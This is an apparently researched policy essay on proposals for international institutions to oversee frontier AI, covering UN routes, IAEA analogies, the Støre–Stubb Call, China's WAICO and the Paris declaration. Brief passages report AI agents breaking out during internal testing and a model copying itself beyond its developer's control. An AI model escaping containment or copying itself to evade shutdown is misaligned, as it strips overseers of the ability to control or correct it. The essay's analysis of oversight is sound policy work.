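Existing mandates let UN staff study extreme risks and rehearse for them, but don't let anyone inspect an AI developer or a biological laboratory, or order either to stop. Some advocates therefore want governments to create new bodies, and in September 2026 the leaders of 20 countries asked the UN's members to consider one for AI. The proposals range from a small research office to a body like the IAEA, and the objections vary a good deal with the proposal.

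### The argument for new bodies

For some dangers, no international body is responsible. Rhodes and Kemp found no global organisation with a mandate for volcanic risk, and the UN's food agencies are set up for regional shortages rather than global ones. Disaster officials can take an interest in such risks, as they did in 2023, but nobody has to continue the work when a grant runs out or an official changes jobs.

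Lack of power is a harder problem. The AI Panel, the support unit of the Biological Weapons Convention and the WHO all depend largely on what companies or governments choose to tell them. Using their mandates more energetically would not help, because governments never included the necessary powers. Governments can sometimes add powers without creating a new organisation, as they did in 1997 when an extra agreement gave IAEA inspectors wider access. But AI has no existing inspectorate that they could strengthen in this way.

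Hazards affect one another. A programme to reflect sunlight could cool the planet, but if a war stopped the programme for long, temperatures would rebound within years. An AI model that helps design vaccines may also help someone design a pathogen. Bodies that each deal with one hazard have little reason to study such connections, and none of them has the job of comparing hazards to see where the next million dollars would do the most good.

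These arguments support different institutions. A body that compares risks needs experts from many fields but no power over anyone, while a body that checks whether promises are kept needs a legal right to inspect particular buildings and records.

### The Office of Strategic Threats

The best-known proposal for a central body came from the Millennium Project, an international network of futurists. Its *200 leaders call for new UN Office to coordinate global research* (2021) reproduces an open letter to Guterres. The signatories wrote that UN agencies dealt with many current problems but that the UN had "no central office" for long-term threats to human survival. They wanted an Office of Strategic Threats to identify and monitor such threats and coordinate research on them. The idea came from a 24-hour online discussion in March 2021 among nearly a thousand experts from 65 countries.

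The network attached a memo limiting the office to dangers that could cause extinction. The memo leaves out water shortages, ethnic violence and the concentration of wealth, so the office would be less likely than a general disaster programme to drift towards familiar problems. But the list of threats is uneven. It includes engineered weapons in the hands of a single person and loss of control over AI, as well as particle accelerator accidents and a weakening of the Earth's magnetic field. The field has weakened and reversed many times in the geological past without any clear link to mass extinctions. Diplomats might stop reading the office's reports if they gave all these threats equal space.

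As a first step, the signatories asked for a General Assembly resolution that September ordering a feasibility study. They addressed the letter to Guterres, who cannot propose resolutions. The memo acknowledges that a government would have to put the idea on the agenda, but it does not name a willing one. The September date left three months, about as long as Malta needed in 1988, when it already had a draft and an ambassador. Five years after the letter, the office does not exist, and there is no sign that the Assembly ordered the study.

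Sceptics can object that the office would have produced more reports for governments to ignore. The asteroid network partly answers this, because governments rely on its warnings even though it has no authority either. But the network has measurements that specialists accept within days, which an office covering everything from gene editing to nuclear escalation would rarely have. A permanent office would at least survive a change of Secretary-General, while Guterres's Futures Lab and risk reports, which cover some of the same topics, may not.

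### Adam Day's alternatives

Seven months before the summit, Adam Day, who heads the Geneva office of the UN University's policy research centre, surveyed the main proposals in *The Summit of the Future is a Chance to 'Human Proof'* (Day, 2024). He sorted them into central bodies with authority over catastrophic risk, scientific panels modelled on the IPCC, and officials who speak for future generations. During two years of consultations, he repeatedly heard "we need an IPCC for existential risks".

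Day thought all of these could make a difference but worried that they resembled "familiar recipes" with a poor record. Some were also politically impossible. Governments were arguing over the Emergency Platform, which he considered quite feasible, so he saw little chance that they would set up a central authority. The Pact for the Future, adopted seven months later, did not create one.

Day also doubts that a central authority would be desirable. He argues that diverse groups solve problems better than small groups of experts, and that a few men made most of the decisions that have endangered humanity. His claim that the research on this is clear goes too far, since one of his main sources is a mathematical model whose relevance to politics other scholars dispute. A body can also centralise analysis without centralising decisions. The Office of Strategic Threats, for example, would have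 advised 193 governments but had no authority over them.

His own suggestions are meant to counteract human habits such as preferring the present and underestimating harm on a huge scale:

- posts and long-term plans that elections cannot disturb, including an envoy for future generations in every government
- a yearly "gap report" comparing catastrophic risks with the world's preparedness
- a promise by each government to spend a fixed share of its money on research and planning for the future
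- legal rights for future generations
- a large joint scientific programme to protect humanity, on the model of CERN, the European physics laboratory

The gap report is the most practical, because UN staff could produce one without a treaty. Day models it on UNEP's yearly comparison of countries' climate promises with their emissions. Unlike emissions, preparedness for catastrophe has no unit of measurement. The UN's 2024 risk survey tried to measure it by asking for opinions, but the scores were hard to interpret. A better report could use things officials can count, such as tested emergency plans. The spending promise has a less encouraging precedent in the target of giving 0.7% of national income as aid, which only a handful of donors meet.

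Day also points out that governments usually act only after decades of research have produced overwhelming agreement, as they did with smoking. He argues that they cannot wait that long for proof of a catastrophe. If he is right, a scientific panel on AI is not enough, and governments also need a way to act on partial evidence.

### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, reached a similar view after the AI accidents of summer 2026. If three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of their products, he remarked, governments would have stepped in, according to Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026). On 21 September, with world leaders gathering in New York, he and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched a joint appeal. President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI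 Models* (2026) gives the full text, which has three demands:

1. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols. These should include mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation by experts with enough access to judge the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They should also make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
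3. UN member states should build on existing international mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution". It would be able to set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

The demand addressed to UN members combines the two strategies that advocates usually present as competing. A government can sign it whether it wants inspectors or only a stronger AI Panel and Global Dialogue. This probably helped the sponsors gather support quickly, but it also makes a signature weak evidence of what a government would accept in a negotiation.

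The wording is cautious too. A call to "explore" an institution can be met without creating one. An institution that can "enable" verification could carry out inspections itself or only develop methods for states to use on each other. It would call a meeting when a threshold is crossed, but the leaders give it no power to stop a company. They set no thresholds and no deadline. They also demand mandatory testing from companies, although only governments can make a test mandatory.

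Still, a threshold that triggers a meeting has some merit. It resembles the asteroid procedure, in which governments agreed beforehand what would count as a warning. The weak point is measurement, because astronomers calculate the odds of an asteroid impact from shared observations, while AI companies run most of the tests on their own models. Independent evaluation therefore has to come first, or the institution's members would not know when to call a meeting.

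At the launch, 22 leaders from 20 countries had signed, according to President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). The extra two were a second Finnish leader and the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen. The countries were:

- in the European Union: Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Ireland, Latvia, the Netherlands and Spain
- elsewhere in Europe and its neighbourhood: Iceland, Moldova, Norway and Türkiye
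- in other regions: Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates

That first list included no Latin American country and no permanent member of the Security Council. France joined on 23 September, the day it chaired the Council's meeting on AI. By 25 September, 26 countries and von der Leyen had signed, according to Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026). The United States, China, Britain, Italy and Poland still had not. On 22 September, Stanciuc had also noted that Japan and India were absent. The signatories include rich countries that could pay for an institution and some with strong AI researchers, but nearly all the companies with the most advanced models are in the United States and China, which have not signed.

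### How far the nuclear agency is a model

People who want an AI institution with powers often cite the IAEA as a model. OpenAI's leaders suggested a similar body for superintelligence in May 2023, and Guterres said the following month that he favoured the idea.

The comparison with nuclear inspection partly works, because chips would play roughly the role that enriched uranium does. Training a frontier AI model takes many thousands of specialised chips, which few companies can make, and data centres that use as much electricity as a city. Inspectors could ask operators to declare their chips, compare the declarations with manufacturers' sales records, and visit the sites. They could then check computing logs for undeclared training and test the finished models.

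An inspector can count chips without knowing what they are computing. A finished model is a file that someone can copy and move within hours. Programmers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power, so a limit based on chips would catch fewer dangerous projects each year. Checking the contents of a training run would expose some of a company's most valuable secrets. Researchers are working on methods that would reveal only whether a run obeyed the rules, but Bengio was still asking the Security Council for such research in 2025.

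The greater difference between the IAEA and an AI inspectorate is political. The IAEA's inspectors work mostly in countries without nuclear weapons. A similar exemption for the leading AI powers would defeat the purpose of an AI inspectorate, because the models that worry people most are in the United States and China.

The agency's history is more useful to advocates than its present form. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities and punish violators without any veto, but the Soviet Union refused. In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed a much weaker plan, centred on sharing civilian technology, and governments accepted it. The IAEA carried out its first inspection in 1962, at a small Norwegian research reactor, and gained its wider inspection role only after the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Insisting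 on full powers from the beginning might have left governments with no agency.

### Three ways to create a body

The General Assembly can create a body by resolution, as it did with the AI Panel. No state has a veto, and the sponsors need only a majority, or two-thirds if the Assembly treats the matter as an important question. But the Assembly cannot give a new body powers over governments that the Assembly itself lacks. An AI office created this way could publish standards and evaluate models that companies submitted voluntarily, but it could not demand entry to a data centre.

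Governments can grant such a right in a treaty, which can also provide for separate dues and a governing council. The treaty would bind only the countries that joined. The drafters would also have to set the conditions for it to take effect, and a demanding condition can delay a treaty indefinitely, as it has with the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. The IAEA's statute needed only 18 ratifications, including at least three from a list of five leading nuclear countries, and the Chemical Weapons Convention needed 65 ratifications from any countries.

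The Security Council offers the fastest and most powerful route to a new institution. In April 1991 it ordered Iraq to accept inspectors looking for chemical, biological and missile programmes, and the new inspectorate had a team in the country within about ten weeks. But Iraq had just lost a war, and no permanent member objected. Any permanent member, including the United States and China, could veto an inspectorate that might visit its own companies.

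Sponsors can combine these routes. The Assembly could open treaty talks while creating an office to develop verification methods, much as its 1988 climate resolution supported a scientific panel and looked ahead to a treaty.

### How long it takes

| Body | Starting point | Founding text agreed | Work began | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Eisenhower's speech, December 1953 | October 1956 | July 1957; first inspection in 1962 | About 3½ years, or more than 8 to the first inspection |
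| Chemical weapons organisation | Working group in Geneva, 1980 | September 1992 | April 1997; inspections from June | 17 years |
| AI Panel | Advisers' final report, September 2024 | August 2025 | Members appointed February 2026; first report in July | 21 months |

The starting points are partly a matter of choice. The IAEA took 11 years, for example, if the count begins with the failed plan of 1946. The Cold War also slowed the talks on chemical weapons. Three cases cannot establish a rule, but they fit the obvious explanation that governments negotiate longer when giving inspectors access to their territory.

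An AI inspectorate would open in mid-2030 if it took as long to set up as the IAEA, or around the end of 2043 if it took as long as the chemical weapons organisation. If AI keeps improving at its present pace, a treaty drafted around today's models would be badly out of date by either year. This is a reason to keep technical details out of the treaty and let the institution update them, though governments are less likely to ratify rules that others can change later.

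Advocates of new bodies can answer that the delay in creating them is a reason to begin now. Some benefits also come before a treaty takes effect. The test-ban commission built most of its monitoring network while waiting for ratifications, and work on verification methods could start with a few interested governments.

### The American refusal

In his September speech to the General Assembly, President Trump dismissed international oversight of AI as a "globalist scheme" (The New Indian Express, *Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence', rejects international regulation of AI*, 2026). He compared people who warn that AI could kill everyone with people who had warned about global warming. He said the Department of Justice would monitor AI (Xinhua, *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI*, 2026) and that he would not stifle something bigger than the industrial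 revolution.

The most serious objection to a new AI institution is that it would depend on the United States. The summer's accidents happened at American companies, and inspectors could not enter American data centres without the US government's consent. The United States is also responsible for paying 22% of the UN's regular budget. In January 2026 Trump ordered the country to leave 66 international organisations, about half of them connected to the UN.

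Two cases suggest that countries reluctant to join a new institution can be brought in. When the Soviet Union rejected the plan for the IAEA in 1954, the United States announced that it would go ahead without it, and the Soviets joined the negotiations the following year. The chemical weapons treaty required members to restrict trade in certain chemicals with countries that stayed out, which put direct pressure on those countries. American chemical companies lobbied for ratification, and the Senate approved the treaty in April 1997, five days before it took effect.

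Governments could try something similar with AI by banning the sale of models that independent experts have not tested. Aguirre wants countries to close their markets to companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements. The 26 countries behind the Call include several large markets, and the European Union already imposes obligations on the makers of the most powerful models sold there.

Market pressure, however, would do less to prevent loss of control than to prevent unsafe products. OpenAI's agents broke out during internal training and testing, before there was anything to sell. A country can ban a finished model, but by then the most dangerous part of its development may be over. The Soviet precedent is also weaker than it looks, because in 1954 the country promoting the agency had the most advanced nuclear industry and could offer others a share of it. The Call's sponsors have nothing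 comparable to offer the United States.

American policy could change, as it did when President Biden left office, and Trump's term ends in January 2029. A treaty text ready by then would save a more willing president several years. Trump's successor might share his views and refuse to sign, but the possibility of a more willing president is a reason to prepare a draft.

### China's own organisation

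China proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. According to *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026), ten of the founders are African, twelve are Asian, and the others include Russia, Brazil and Cuba. By November, WAICO had 38 founding members. That month China became the first country to ratify the agreement, as reported in Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026), but it was still working to get the organisation running.

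The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is not a UN body, although its agreement endorses the purposes of the UN Charter, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. The next day he told the Shanghai conference that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", as quoted in Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

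The agreement aims to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair", but Chinese officials emphasize access most. Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said China would focus on practical cooperation and building skills in developing countries (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on November 9, 2026*, 2026). Two weeks earlier, he had called for respect for every country's "digital sovereignty" and its right to choose its own path (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on October 26, 2026*, 2026). He did not mention inspections, thresholds or limits on frontier models in either answer.

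This gives countries without advanced AI something the Call promises only in general terms. It also makes a universal safety institution harder to build. If one organisation offers technology without inspections and another requires inspections but offers less technology, many governments will join the first. The IAEA avoided this problem by both providing technology and carrying out inspections, so countries accepted inspectors partly to get reactors.

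Supporters of a safety body can reply that the two organisations need not be rivals. Kazakhstan co-founded WAICO and signed the Call, so at least one government sees no contradiction. WAICO could also develop a safety role later, as the IAEA did. That role would matter only if China accepted foreign scrutiny of its own developers, and its stress on sovereignty suggests it would resist.

President Emmanuel Macron of France has proposed a different kind of joint project. He told the Assembly that nobody wanted to be a vassal of the great powers and suggested that countries pool money and computing power to build an advanced open-source model, according to 정 (2026), in *뉴욕 유엔 총회 첫날...AI 논의가 핵보다 뜨거웠다*. The project could make participating countries more independent and let their experts study a frontier model directly. It would also add another competitor to the AI race, and nobody could recall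 the model after its release.

### A shrinking UN

This is a difficult time to create new institutions at the UN. Guterres launched the UN80 reform programme in March 2025 to find savings, review old mandates and consider mergers. The Assembly approved a regular budget of about $3.45 billion for 2026, about 7% less than the year before, and abolished more than 2,500 posts. Members had not paid $1.57 billion in dues by the end of 2025, and the United States owed most of it. In January 2026 Guterres warned that the UN could run out of cash by July.

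The UN's cash shortage is worse than its budget suggests. Its financial rules require it to credit unspent money back to members, even when it could not spend that money because members had not paid. A new office might win approval and then be unable to fill its posts. Governments that have just agreed to merge agencies and retire old mandates will also ask why they should create another institution.

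An office inside the Secretariat would have to stay very small or find donors, who bring their own problems. A treaty organisation would be less exposed to the UN's budget problems. The IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) collect dues from their own members and do not draw on the UN's regular budget. If the 26 countries behind the Call equally split an annual budget the size of the OPCW's €70 million, each would pay less than €3 million a year. An AI inspectorate would probably need to pay higher salaries to compete with AI companies for staff. Rich countries could afford this, but it is uncertain whether they would be willing to fund it.

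Cost is also a weaker objection to new institutions that replace existing ones. Some of the UN80 savings could in principle pay for a small unit on catastrophic risk, staffed by people who already work on disasters, technology and foresight in separate offices. Guterres could have created such a unit without a vote, and his successor could too.

### Bodies without powers

Governments that dislike a proposal can weaken it instead of rejecting it. For AI, the likely result is an institution with an impressive name, a small staff and no inspection rights. This might be worse than no institution, because leaders could point to it as proof that they had acted, and companies could cite its approval. It would also compete with the AI Panel for experts and money.

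Supporters of starting small point to the IAEA, whose inspections grew over four decades, and to the IPCC, which led to a treaty within four years of its founding. Other institutions have stayed small. The Biological Weapons Convention's support unit, for example, has gained one permanent post since it opened in 2006. Growth seems to depend on outside events and powerful governments. The IAEA gained its wider role when both superpowers wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. It gained extra access after Iraq deceived its inspectors.

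The founding text can still make growth easier. Sponsors of an AI institution could ask it to suggest elements of a future treaty, as Malta did for the climate. They could also set a date for reviewing its powers, or require members to meet within days of a serious incident. Such clauses are easy to accept and would let governments act quickly if an accident changed their minds.

### Acting outside the UN

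Many governments would rather avoid the UN's consensus rules and budget fights. On 9 November 2026, less than seven weeks after the Security Council's meeting on AI, nine governments and nine companies signed a declaration in Paris. The Élysée calls it the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), while the Government of the Netherlands uses the more formal title *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

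| Governments | Companies |
|---|---|
| Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone, United Kingdom | Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Synthesia |

The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models, covering misuse in cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction as well as loss of control. They agree to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format, work towards shared definitions of AI incidents and build early-warning systems. Governments promise safe channels for whistleblowers. The companies promise mechanisms to shut down their models, including during training and internal use, when the summer's accidents happened.

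These promises are more specific than the Call. The signatories include OpenAI and Hugging Face, two companies involved in the July break-in, as well as Britain and Japan, neither of which was on the Call's list in September. It would have been hard to bring companies and governments together so quickly through a UN negotiation.

The commitments have specific qualifications. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate" and in line with "existing practices and arrangements", which lets a company continue what it already does. Their shutdown promise covers only operations "within their control", so it would not cover a model that had copied itself to someone else's computers. The signatories agreed to explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help, but created no mechanism to check compliance. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French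 Center for AI Safety, one of the organisers of the Red Lines campaign, complained that the text lacks teeth.

Participation is narrow as well. Neither the American nor the Chinese government signed, and Google, Meta, Amazon, xAI and all Chinese developers are absent. Earlier agreements outside the UN drew wider participation. Both the United States and China signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, and 16 companies, including Google, Meta and a Chinese developer, made safety commitments at the Seoul summit in 2024. Working outside the UN therefore removes some procedural obstacles but does not guarantee that the two governments that matter most will join.

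Small groups also leave out most countries, although an escaped AI agent or engineered virus could reach any of them. Sierra Leone is the only African signatory of the Paris text. Defenders of small groups can answer that more countries may join later. Eight governments began drafting the IAEA's statute. The group grew to 12, including the Soviet Union and India, and 81 countries then debated the text at UN headquarters. A Paris group that developed working tests and an incident register could offer them to the UN in the same way.

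Clubs often lack an incentive to take that last step, because admitting more members means sharing control. For now, more governments are working with each other outside the UN. Britain and Norway agreed on 12 November to cooperate on AI security and international governance, among other subjects, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, has also said he wants to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's coming G20 presidency. The United States, China and India are all G20 members, but the group works by consensus, so any of them could block a deal there too.
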